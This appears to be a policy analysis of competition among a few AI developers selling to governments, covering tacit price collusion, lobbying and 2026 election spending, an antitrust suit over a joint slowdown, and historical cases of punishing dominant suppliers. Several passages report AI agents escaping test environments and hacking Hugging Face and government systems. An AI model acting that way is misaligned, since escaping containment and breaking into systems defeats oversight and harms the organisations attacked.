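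On these results, US agencies with four developers to choose from for office work are fairly safe from tacit collusion, and the Pentagon, with three, is somewhat less safe. The risk is greatest for the hardest work, such as finding software flaws, because it has the fewest suitable suppliers. But sellers in the laboratory have identical products and no shared investors. Real developers sell different products, which should make it harder for them to settle on a common price, but they also share investors, which could make them less eager to undercut one another.

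### How government buying affects the risk

Governments make collusion easier when they publish what they pay. GSA lists vendors' discounts and expiry dates online, so a developer can see a rival's discount immediately and match it before losing much business. But the list also lets small agencies see what others are paying, which they couldn't do if prices were secret.

Repeated awards also help sellers keep prices up, because a firm that undercuts its rivals at one agency will soon face them at another, where they can undercut it in return. High switching costs have a similar effect, because a developer gains little by offering a 10 per cent discount if most agencies would not switch for it.

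Large contracts make collusion harder to sustain, because they increase the reward for undercutting. Suppose two firms with d at 0.6 usually share a yearly profit of £60 million, and one exceptional contract would bring in £180 million. A firm that shares the contract gets £90 million now and expects future profits worth 30 × 0.6/0.4 = £45 million, a total of £135 million. A firm that undercuts gets £180 million. The two firms would therefore compete for this contract, even though they would keep the price high on an ordinary one. A government that combines its agencies' orders into a few big awards can make rivals compete harder, although the losers may leave the market.

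Rapid technical change also helps keep prices down. A developer whose lead is likely to last only a few months has good reason to win as many customers as it can before a rival catches up. Open-weight models limit what sellers can charge, though much more for routine work than for the hardest tasks.

Metered prices make collusion harder because they are difficult to compare. Suppose Arden charges £10 per million tokens and needs 2 million to process a batch of claims, while Brook charges £12 but needs only 1.5 million. Arden's price per token is lower, but a batch costs £20 with Arden and £18 with Brook. Developers would struggle to police a common price when the price per token is such a poor guide to the cost of the work. Agencies also find prices hard to compare, and the research firm Gartner complains that vendors do not make clear how they count and bill tokens.

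### Is there evidence of coordinated pricing?

A lawsuit alleges that developers agreed to slow development, but there is no public evidence that they have coordinated the prices they charge governments. In 2025 each new price was the same as the last or lower. A cut from $1 to 42 cents is mostly publicity, so xAI's offer of a longer term and free engineers is better evidence that the firms were competing.

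The changes of 2026 are more ambiguous. OpenAI moved to metered pricing in September, and Anthropic followed in October with a similar structure and an end date only about a month later. This could suggest collusion, in which one firm often raises its price and the others follow. But private companies had already been moving from subscriptions to metered prices, which explains the timing at least as well. Google also kept its price at 47 cents, which would work against a joint effort to raise prices.

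HHS's contract with Anthropic suggests a subtler way that rivals might compete less. Timm thought OpenAI or Google might have grounds to challenge the contract, but wondered whether they would bother if they were already selling to the department. Companies that sell to the same customer can come to leave one another's contracts alone. So far this is only a lawyer's speculation. HHS's planned competition for a longer-term contract should give some indication of how hard the developers will bid against each other.

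Google's offer expires on 28 February 2027 and xAI's in March. If both then adopted discounts close to OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and all four held their prices while their costs fell, there would be serious reason to suspect tacit collusion. There would be much less reason to worry if either undercut OpenAI and Anthropic instead.

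## Do a few large developers lobby as one?

Developers that compete on price can still want the same laws, such as lenient liability rules. If they campaigned for those laws together, a government that bought from several developers would face a single lobby.

### Why opposition makes lobbying expensive

The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that small groups organise more easily than large ones, because each member gets a bigger share of what the group wins. Suppose a change in the law would be worth £30 million to an industry, and the campaign for it would cost £5 million. With four equal firms, each would gain £7.5 million, so any one of them would pay for the whole campaign if it had to. With 30 equal firms, each would gain £1 million and would rather wait for someone else to pay. Having only a few firms therefore makes a campaign easier to fund, as well as making tacit collusion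 on price easier.

This assumes the firms want the same law. *Protection For Sale* (Grossman and Helpman, 1992) models politicians who care about both contributions and the welfare of voters. The model builds on an auction analysed by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston, in which several bidders offer the same decision-maker different sums for different decisions.

Suppose a lenient liability rule would be worth £100 million to Arden, and a minister would want £20 million of political support to make up for the harm to voters. If nobody lobbies against the rule, Arden offers £20 million and keeps £80 million. Suppose instead that Brook markets itself as the safe developer and would lose £70 million under the lenient rule. Brook would pay up to £70 million to stop it, so Arden has to offer £90 million and keeps only £10 million. If Brook stood to lose £90 million, Arden would have to offer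 £110 million, which is more than the rule is worth to it, and the strict rule would stay.

If the lenient rule were instead worth £50 million to each firm, the two would act as one lobby, paying £20 million between them and keeping £80 million. Opposition takes away most of a lobby's gain and sometimes defeats the lobby. But when Arden pays £90 million and wins, the politicians collect the money and the voters still bear the harm. Rivalry between lobbies helps voters only if the lobby that shares their preference can bid enough to win.

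*Protection For Sale* is about tariffs, and economists have mostly tested its theory on them. Producers that sell materials to other industries and the producers that buy those materials have opposing interests in tariffs. *Lobbying Competition Over Trade Policy* studied both groups using data from more than 40 countries, and the results fit the theory.

### Together or alone

Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, found that firms in more concentrated industries lobby together less, the opposite of what Olson's argument alone would predict. They matched nearly 3,450 companies and trade associations that had lobbied the US government on trade policy to their industries, then calculated how much of each industry's lobbying spending from 1999 to 2001 came from individual firms and how much from trade associations. Individual firms accounted for more than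 90 per cent of the spending in 40 to 55 per cent of industries, depending on the sample. Trade associations accounted for that much in only 15 to 20 per cent.

Firms lobbied alone more often when the four largest produced more of the industry's output, and when customers could not easily switch between firms' products. Firms' underlying tendency to lobby alone was an estimated 18 to 27.5 percentage points higher in industries with distinctive products than in those with interchangeable ones. The estimated difference in the observed share of lobbying done alone was only about 4 to 6 points, partly because many industries were already at one extreme.

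In Bombardini and Trebbi's explanation, a firm that wins a tariff on its own product alone can raise its price, but it will lose customers if a domestic rival sells something almost identical. Such a firm does better with a tariff on the whole industry, which a trade association can ask for. A firm with a distinctive product can raise its price and keep its customers, so it lobbies for itself.

A ministry wants interchangeable models so that it can threaten to switch developers, but the more interchangeable the models become, the more reason developers have to lobby together. Bombardini and Trebbi also report, from an earlier version of their work, that industries that lobbied mainly through associations won more trade protection. Evidence about tariffs from 25 years ago is a weak guide to AI law, though the incentive to lobby together should be similar for any rule that raises an industry's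 prices.

*Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2024) models how a merger affects lobbying. It starts with two firms selling the same product at a cost of 1 a unit. The price is A + R − Q, where Q is total output and R is what favourable regulation adds, for example by burdening a competing product. In the simplest case, the politician's loss from this regulation is R²/2. If A is 11, the two firms together earn 2(10 + R)²/9. The politician chooses the R that maximises the firms' joint profit minus the loss, which is 8, and the firms pay 8²/2 = 32 in lobbying to cover the loss. If they merge, the single firm earns (10 + R)²/4, the best R rises to 10, and lobbying rises to 50. Favourable regulation is worth more to the merged firm because competition no longer passes part of the benefit on to customers.

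Cowgill and colleagues then tracked about 15,000 companies that publish accounts in the United States from 1999 to 2017, in half-year steps. They counted firms that later merged as one unit from the start, so that combining two lobbying budgets would not look like an increase. After an average merger, the unit spent $70,000 to $180,000 more on lobbying every half-year, an increase of about 15 to 35 per cent. The increase was larger when the merging firms were big or in the same industry, and trade associations also spent more. Campaign contributions rose by $4,000 to $10,000, but this rise was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis.

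Firms choose when to merge, so the increase might have some other cause. Cowgill and colleagues checked this by using economy-wide waves of mergers, which no single company controls, and got similar results. They also acknowledge an earlier study that found no strong link between how concentrated an industry is and how concentrated its lobbying is. They predict the opposite effect when a rule helps one firm at another's expense, because a merger would then end a political fight. Keeping developers separate matters most when their interests conflict in this way, as they did in American politics in 2026.

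### The money in the 2026 midterms

Two networks of AI donors opposed each other in the November congressional elections. Both ran super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future wanted light federal rules in place of state laws, and Public First wanted stricter regulation. The spending and results below come from a tally that NDTV Profit carried after the vote, when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The information on donations comes from Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) and Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026).

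| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spent on the midterms | over $63 million | at least $54 million |
| Candidates elected | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Personal gifts | $1 million from Anthropic's Dario Amodei | $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife |
| Company money | at least $40 million from Anthropic to an affiliated group | part of $50 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their investment firm |

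OpenAI said the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Anthropic gave as a company, but on condition that the group not spend the money on elections, so little or none of the $63 million should be Anthropic's. Andreessen Horowitz is an investor in OpenAI but does not speak for it. A limit on contractors' political gifts would therefore change little unless it also covered executives and investors.

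The networks clashed most directly over Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law and ran in a Democratic primary in Manhattan in June. Bores lost after Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and Public First spent $15 million for him. Sledge, counting from federal records, puts the combined total slightly lower, at $21.3 million, or 42 per cent of what the two networks spent on primaries. Neither side could have wanted to spend so much on one seat, but as in the auction, each had to keep spending because the other did.

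Leading the Future's victory mobilised supporters of AI regulation, and OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million. Public First then helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote California's and Colorado's AI laws, to the House.

Leading the Future's higher success rate is weak evidence of its influence, because it backed many candidates in safe seats. It also cannot count on the support of every candidate it backed. It spent over $2 million on advertisements supporting Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of the state AI rules that its donors oppose. But a group that wants little regulation needs fewer allies. Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate, so 41 senators can stop one.

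The developers' lobbying budgets are small beside these sums. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million in the first half of the year, against $3.1 million in all of 2025. In the second quarter, Anthropic spent nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, compared with $2.69 million for Microsoft, $3.57 million for Google and $5.99 million for Meta. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI's figure was about 18 per cent higher than in the first quarter, which implies roughly $2.2 million for the half-year. At its second-quarter rate, OpenAI would take about five years to spend as much on lobbying as the Brockmans gave to Leading the Future.

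Each company hires its own lobbyists, as Bombardini and Trebbi would expect of a few firms with distinctive products. Both companies' disclosures covered cybersecurity, but Anthropic's also covered export controls, AI safety standards and defence procurement, while OpenAI's covered copyright and privacy.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) argues that the rivalry between the two networks matters less than the amount the industry spends. AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the midterms, and the centre, which campaigns for limits on political money, thinks this drowns out everyone else. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70 per cent of Americans opposed building AI data centres near them. The two networks disagree about regulating models, but both promote AI, so neither had much reason to spend money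 representing that majority.

Even so, forty-three cities voted to restrict data centres, and dozens of Democrats won on platforms hostile to the technology industry. The developers and their backers clearly did not act as one lobby in 2026, at least on the regulation of frontier models.

### Where the rivals agree

Developers aligned much more closely in September. After a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone within a decade, Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling on the industry to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk endorsed the idea the same day, according to Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for some safety conversations.

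Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption or a law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed the next day that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Later that month, two of the companies' chief executives told the UN Security Council that they were willing to slow down, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

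Six technology executives, including Brockman, also signed a voluntary safety agreement with President Trump. Their companies agreed to work with "independent auditors" and to make sure their AI does not break into computer systems in unintended ways. The agreement followed a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A voluntary agreement is easier to satisfy than a law, so signing it is weak evidence that the signatories would accept binding rules.

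Altman has welcomed the idea of a federal framework with consistent safety requirements. Senators were already negotiating one, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test their products. Federal courts would have a role in blocking unsafe models. The package would also stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks.

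The developers' allies disagree about whether a national standard should replace state rules. Leading the Future's affiliate has run ads in favor of this, while Public First's affiliate opposes it and Amodei has called federal pre-emption "too blunt". The companies agree that some federal testing should exist, but not on what states should give up in exchange.

Their agreement did not persuade the government. Trump dismissed the calls within two days, asking when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A lobby that loses its argument with the president has not captured the executive, though his question could support either side. The leaders may have asked for ruinous rules out of real fear, or because they expected the rules to ruin someone else.

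### The antitrust suit

On 18 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies broke the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They are suing on behalf of all paying subscribers for triple damages and an order stopping the alleged agreement.

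Stan explains that the complaint contains no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance, and describe the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the companies would need a waiver, and they went ahead without one. The plaintiffs present this as proof that the companies knew the legal risk.

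The plaintiffs object to competitors who "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", a phrase quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They do not object to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. The suit does not depend on the companies' motives, and the complaint does not allege that their fears are fake. Proving an agreement will probably be the hard part, because four executives can praise the same idea in public without promising one another anything. Lehane's remark about weeks of joint work makes the case stronger than the public praise alone would.

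If the four developers agreed to hold back their next models, a government ministry with contracts with all of them could not get a better model by switching between them.

### An exemption for safety cooperation

Congress was working on an exemption before Amodei asked for one. On 23 July, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act, which also has sponsors from both parties in the House. It would let developers share information about threats, such as the theft or weaponisation of their models, and coordinate their responses. These threats include distillation, in which a foreign rival trains its own model on an American model's answers. Senator Adam Schiff's office (2026) says that the Attorney General could ask a court to stop companies that abused the law.

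The bill would keep price-fixing, dividing up markets, boycotts and monopolisation illegal, according to the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) from Senator Adam Schiff's office. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before acting together, and would have to prove that the exemption covered them. Google supports the bill, but so does Encode AI, a group that has also called for binding government rules.

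Representative Bob Latta offered a version for the annual defence bill that would go further. Under the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, companies could also work together on strategies to reduce security risks "via delaying". Senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence bill earlier in the year, Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

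These two kinds of cooperation affect customers very differently. Suppose Arden finds that a sequence of requests makes its model reveal how to attack a power grid, and it warns Brook. Both firms fix the flaw, and customers lose nothing they should have had. If Arden and Brook instead agree not to release new models before June, every customer waits, and the firms no longer compete to be first.

### What the critics fear

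Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said in September that "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq, a legal analysis site. A moat here is whatever keeps competitors out. Regulation can raise the cost of entry, while an exemption lets the firms already inside coordinate, so together they could do more harm than either alone. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, similarly used the phrase "regulatory capture" for the law that Amodei proposed in November, which would require outside tests of frontier models and let the government block risky training.

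Max von Thun, who directs the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that companies should not be allowed to form a "safety cartel". He thinks many of their views on safety are "very genuinely held", but he also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable because cheaper models are catching up and both companies need investors. Kristy Loke of King's College London finds it suspicious that the two companies asked for a slower pace just as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting them. She too thinks they are worried about both safety and money.

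Ferguson's Democratic predecessor, Lina Khan, agrees that the companies need no exemption, because existing laws cover dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says that antitrust law does not prohibit genuine work on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a specific concern. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

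Loke's point about timing is the most specific of these objections, but the timing has other explanations. The calls came weeks after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face and days after the resignation at Anthropic, whereas Chinese models had been catching up for much longer. A company with both motives would also have spoken up in September, so the date cannot show which mattered more.

### Why the developers may mean it

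Developers may want to slow down simply because they believe AI is dangerous. Some of the evidence for that danger comes from events that have already happened. Tom's Hardware reports that the models which hacked Hugging Face also compromised systems belonging to the Australian and Canadian governments. A firm inventing a threat to keep rivals out probably wouldn't choose one that made its own product look unsafe.

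Developers' actions are better evidence of their sincerity than their speeches, as long as the actions require some sacrifice. Suppose an official thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or merely protecting its market. If 90 per cent of sincere developers would call for safety rules, and 80 per cent of the others would too, hearing such a call should raise the official's estimate that the developer is sincere only from 50 to 53 per cent. If 60 per cent of sincere developers would halt their own training after an accident, but only 20 per cent of the others would, a halt should raise the estimate from 50 to 75 per cent.

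In late September, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time, after its agents had again escaped a secure test environment. Anthropic gave up sales in the spring, when it limited Claude Mythos to selected organisations. Neither decision proves that safety was the motive, since a company may stop training to limit its legal liability or calm its staff, and a restricted release can be good publicity. But both companies gave something up while their rivals were free to carry on, and a firm interested only in protecting its market would have had less reason to do that.

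A firm that believes in the danger may still refuse to slow down alone. Suppose Arden thinks that three more months of testing would save it £2 billion by preventing accidents. If it delays alone, it loses £5 billion of business to Brook, so it goes ahead. If both delay, neither takes the other's customers and each loses only £1 billion, so Arden would agree to a joint delay. On this view, Amodei needed his rivals' agreement because the danger was real and competition prevented any one firm from acting on it.

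A cartel would also want an agreement to slow down. If a joint delay saved two firms £3 billion each on computers, both would profit from it even if they thought the danger was imaginary. Wanting to slow down together is therefore consistent with either concern about the danger or a desire for profit, while slowing down alone is much harder to explain as self-interest.

Cooperation on safety also need not involve prices. American antitrust agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. Mondaq suggests their statement could be a model for AI, but notes that it does not cover the pace of development, capabilities or release dates. Kanter and Woodward appear to think existing law leaves enough room for such cooperation.

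Companies' lawyers are evidently less sure. Just Security, an online journal of security law, explains that antitrust analysis is slow and depends on the facts of each case, so busy researchers may never ask for permission to contact their counterparts elsewhere. Small companies have less legal help. Mondaq adds that official guidance binds only the agencies, so private plaintiffs can still sue, as the subscribers in *Buist* did. This is a good argument for a narrow exemption that lets companies share information about threats. It is a weaker argument for letting them agree on a pace of development, because a government that thought a delay necessary could order one itself and answer to voters for it.

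### Telling a sincere rule from a protective one

The same people can be both frightened and self-interested, so officials will learn more from reading a proposed rule than from judging its sponsors' motives. A rule can protect leading developers by requiring too little of them or too much of everyone else.

Fixed costs are an obvious sign of the second problem. An annual audit costing £20 million would take 0.1 per cent of a developer's revenue of £20 billion, but 40 per cent of a start-up's revenue of £50 million. A rule aimed at danger would apply to any model that could be dangerous, whoever made it, and the state could pay for small firms' tests. The Frontier Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July, bases its audit requirements on a company's revenue and resources, which should spare start-ups. Its weakness is that a small company might one day train a dangerous model.

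Rules that require too little are harder to spot, because they may look strict. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would let the government block a model, but only above a high threshold of harm. A useful check is to apply a proposed rule to its sponsor's own record. If the rule would have allowed every model the developer has released and every accident it has had, it mainly protects the developer.

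A coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), whose members include Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, wrote to Senate leaders in September. It asked for binding standards set by the government rather than by companies and for mandatory independent audits, and it wanted states to keep the right to pass stricter laws. Most of these groups don't sell AI, so they have less to gain from rules that keep out competitors, although some depend on donors with strong views about AI. A developer that supported all three demands would give up control over the standards, the choice of auditor, and the protection a weak federal law could give it from stricter state laws. Developers that support testing but want to write the tests, or to end state laws in exchange, deserve more suspicion.

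An antitrust exemption calls for similar checks. The safeguards in the Schiff–Banks bill, such as advance notice and the burden of proof, make it hard to disguise a price agreement as a safety discussion. They would protect customers less if the exemption also covered agreements to delay, because customers would object to the delay itself. Congress could instead let companies share evidence of a danger and leave the decision to delay to a public official, who would publish the reasons and set an end date. A developer worried mainly about the danger should be willing to accept that, since it would still get the delay.

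## Can a government punish a supplier when only a few exist?

A government that catches a supplier cheating can refuse to buy from it again. This threat works only if the government can do without the supplier, and each exclusion makes the next one harder because the remaining suppliers do more of the work. Suppose four developers, Arden, Brook, Crane and Dunmore, each do a quarter of a ministry's AI work. If the ministry excludes Arden and the others divide Arden's share equally, each has a third. If it then excludes Brook too, the remaining two each have half.

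| Suppliers left | Share of each | Sum of squared shares | High prices can last if d is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 33% | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The last column repeats the earlier thresholds for tacit collusion, given as values of d, which measures how much firms value next year's profit. If d is 0.6, firms could keep prices high only in a market of two, where they would share an extra £60 million a year.

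Suppose Arden overcharges the ministry by £20 million a year, and moving its work elsewhere would cost a one-off £10 million. The ministry should exclude Arden. If Brook later does the same, excluding it would also cost £10 million, but the two remaining firms could then charge up to £60 million a year more. The ministry would lose less by tolerating Brook's overcharging, and Brook can work this out too. With 30 equal suppliers the problem would hardly arise, because excluding one would raise the others' shares only from 3.3 to 3.4 per cent.

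Having few suppliers does help in one way. Each has more business to lose, and more to gain from a rival's exclusion, so it has a reason to report a rival that cheats, though it won't if it is cheating in the same way.

### Tagging offenders in England and Wales

Courts and prisons in England and Wales use electronic tags to check that people on bail or early release are at home during curfew. Three companies shared this work from 1999, but new contracts in 2005 went to only two, G4S and Serco. Each covered its own part of the country, according to the National Audit Office's *The Ministry of Justice’s electronic monitoring contracts* (2013), so this was divided supply. The government had spent £722 million on the contracts by 2013.

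The ministry came to dispute how both firms billed. They charged for each court order, so Serco billed four times for one person who wore a single tag under four orders. They also went on charging after monitoring had stopped, until a court or prison formally closed the case. In one case, G4S charged about £4,700 for 935 days with no equipment installed. In another, Serco charged about £15,500 for almost five years, though it had never managed to install the equipment. The firms said they were following the contract, and the courts had often failed to send the paperwork that would have ended the charges.

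Having a second supplier's bills to compare would not have exposed the overcharging, because G4S and Serco counted in the same way. The ministry also had no records of its own, since a plan to give officials access to the firms' databases had ended in 2006. It noticed the problem only when it asked bidders for data before the next round of contracts and G4S's figures looked odd.

G4S and Serco withdrew from that competition in summer 2013. The ministry still had to extend their existing contracts into 2014 to keep the service going, even though the Serious Fraud Office had opened a criminal investigation. Another large outsourcing company, Capita, then took over. The ministry parted with two smaller suppliers in succession while trying to develop better tags, according to the National Audit Office's *Electronic monitoring infographic* (2017), and the new service was expected to arrive five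 years late. That delay overstates the harm from losing G4S and Serco, because the National Audit Office's *The new generation electronic monitoring programme* blamed an "overly ambitious and high risk strategy".

The government did get money back from both suppliers. Serco agreed in December 2013 to repay £68.5 million. G4S first offered £23.3 million in credit notes, then settled in 2014 for £121.3 million. Together the settlements equal about a quarter of what the government had spent on the contracts, though they also covered other items.

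Criminal penalties took longer and were for hiding profits rather than for the billing. The Serious Fraud Office's *SFO receives approval for DPA with G4S Care & Justice Services* (2020) explains that prosecutors did not have enough evidence about the billing to expect a conviction. They found that G4S had hidden its true profits from the ministry in 2011 and 2012 so that the ministry would not try to cut the company's revenue. G4S's subsidiary accepted responsibility for three fraud offences in return for a deferred prosecution, in which the state suspends the charges while the company keeps to agreed conditions. A Serco subsidiary had made a similar deal over hidden profits the year before, according to Red Lion Chambers' *Michael Goodwin QC was instructed by the Serious Fraud Office* (2019).

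Neither G4S nor Serco lost its place as a government supplier. *Taxpayer compensated for overcharging as cross-government contracts review concludes*, a government press release from December 2013, reports that officials reviewed 28 of the two firms' largest contracts, worth £5.9 billion, and asked both for "corporate renewal plans". Serco kept its contract to take prisoners to court, although its staff had recorded prisoners as ready for court when they were not. It gave up its profits on that contract and worked under supervision. The Serious Fraud Office called G4S's business "a major UK government supplier" in 2020, and Serco took over tagging again in 2024. Dependence was only one reason for this leniency, as the cross-government review had also found no further wrongdoing. But on the day the government announced that finding, the ministry referred two more G4S contracts to prosecutors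 after its own review.

Fines could in principle replace exclusion. G4S's penalty of £38.5 million was three times the £21.4 million that prosecutors estimated it had gained, less a 40 per cent discount. Including the £21.4 million itself and £5.9 million in costs, being caught cost the firm about £66 million. On those figures, G4S could have expected to profit from the fraud only if it put its chance of being caught below about one in three. A ministry without its own records may well catch less than a third of the firms that defraud it.

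### Why prosecutors spared KPMG

Auditors check companies' accounts on behalf of investors, and American law requires every public company to have one. Five firms dominated this work until June 2002, when a jury convicted Arthur Andersen over destroying documents about Enron, an energy company that had collapsed. Andersen's clients left and around 28,000 people lost their jobs, according to The Spokesman-Review. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm could not be saved.

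That same year, prosecutors had a strong case against KPMG, one of the four survivors. KPMG admitted to fraudulently selling tax shelters to wealthy clients, who used them to claim at least $11 billion in false losses. The government put the unpaid tax at $2.5 billion or more. A guilty verdict would have barred KPMG from working for public companies, according to Accounting Today's *KPMG Agrees to $456M Shelter Settlement*. That would probably have left three large firms.

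Prosecutors deferred the charge instead. The IRS, the American tax authority, set out the terms in *KPMG to Pay $456 Million for Criminal Violations* (2005). KPMG had to pay the $456 million, close two parts of its tax practice, stop selling ready-made tax schemes and accept an outside monitor for three years. Prosecutors also charged nine people, most of them former partners of the firm. KPMG kept to the terms, and the government dropped the case against it after the agreement expired at the end of 2006.

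It is unclear whether the small number of audit firms decided the outcome. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, spoke of protecting "innocent workers and others" from a conviction. "Others" could include clients and investors, but he did not mention competition. The clearest argument for preserving the number of firms came from an outsider, the law professor Tanina Rostain, who told the Los Angeles Times (2005) that few firms could audit the largest companies, so "we need a certain number of them around". Fear of more job losses might have produced the same settlement in an industry of 20 firms. Still, KPMG's clients would have had only three other large firms to turn to, one fewer than Andersen's had.

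### A short ban for S&P and a long one for Egan-Jones

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay, and many regulations use those grades to limit which bonds banks, insurers and pension funds may hold. Two cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), their US regulator, show how differently a large and a small supplier can fare.

In 2015 the SEC accused Standard & Poor's (S&P), the largest rating agency, of loosening its criteria to get more work rating bonds backed by commercial mortgages, and of misleading investors about the change. S&P paid more than $58 million to the SEC and $19 million to two states, and agreed to stop rating one type of these bonds for a year, according to the SEC (2015).

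Egan-Jones, a small rating agency, falsely claimed years of experience in rating government and asset-backed securities (bonds repaid from a pool of loans or similar assets). The SEC barred it from rating both classes for at least 18 months (SEC, *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars*, 2013). When the firm applied to return, the SEC doubted that it had enough money and managers to produce sound ratings, as Bloomberg Law reported in *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026). The SEC rejected the application in August 2026, so the ban has now lasted more than 13 years.

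The offences differ, and it makes sense to keep a firm out of a field in which it lied about its experience. But excluding Egan-Jones also affected almost nobody. At the end of 2023 it had 0.7 per cent of outstanding ratings. S&P had half of them, and 55 per cent of those on government bonds, so the SEC could hardly have banned it from rating governments for 13 years.

### Did more rating agencies help?

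Congress had tried to make the large credit rating agencies easier to replace. The purposes of its *Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006* include "fostering accountability, transparency, and competition". In 2007, S&P, Moody's and Fitch had 98.8 per cent of outstanding ratings. At the end of 2023 they still had 94.15 per cent, according to the SEC (2025).

The three largest agencies' share of all ratings understates the success of smaller agencies, because three-quarters of ratings are on government bonds, where the three are strongest. They have about 79 per cent of the rest. In asset-backed securities, two smaller agencies, DBRS and KBRA, together have a third of the ratings, and the specialist AM Best rates more insurers than any of the three. S&P's one-year ban was within asset-backed securities, where it now has its most substantial rivals.

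More competition may also have made ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the effects of Fitch's growth from a minor agency into a serious rival. In the typical industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007, but its share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch had a larger share, S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings, and those ratings were a poorer guide to bond prices.

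Ratings also predicted default less well where Fitch's share was high. Companies that S&P rated as risky were 2.2 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safe, compared with 7.7 times where Fitch's share was low.

Becker and Milbourn found that companies' accounts predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, which suggests that Fitch didn't simply expand where default was hard to predict. They prefer two explanations, both of which depend on borrowers paying for their own ratings. An agency that expects to lose business to a rival has less to gain from protecting its reputation, and a borrower can shop around for the highest rating.

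Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the evidence in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* and found no link between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings after accounting for hidden differences between industries. But a later study of companies in many countries, described in HKUST's *Market Power and Credit Ratings Globally and Japan* (2023), supports Becker and Milbourn, finding that global agencies inflated their ratings more after losing market power.

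Even if the effect is real, it may not carry over to AI. Investors rely on ratings, but borrowers choose the agency. A ministry chooses the model it will use, so developers compete to satisfy the user. The two cases look more alike when the ministry and the public want different things. A claimant for disability benefit relies on the model's accuracy but has no say in which one the ministry buys. If officials mainly want a cheap model that rarely refuses a request, competing developers have reason to supply one.

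### Would it be easier to exclude an AI developer?

Exclusion has sometimes worked. Andersen's clients found other auditors, and tagging continued after G4S and Serco left. The Pentagon moved most of its classified work off Claude in a little over six months. In each case, at least one large firm could take over the work. Newcomers seldom could, and the Ministry of Justice's hurried search for one among small suppliers went badly.

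New firms have entered AI much faster than auditing or credit ratings. No firm has joined the four large auditors since 2002, and smaller rating agencies took 16 years to gain less than five percentage points of market share. Elon Musk started xAI in 2023, and two years later it had a Pentagon contract. But training costs have risen steeply since then, so a start-up would need far more money to do the same. Open-weight models reduce the need for new suppliers for routine work.

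Replacing an AI developer is probably harder than replacing an auditor, because a new auditor applies the same accounting rules. It is probably easier than replacing a tagging firm, which has equipment in thousands of homes. The Pentagon found that connecting and approving a new model takes the most time.

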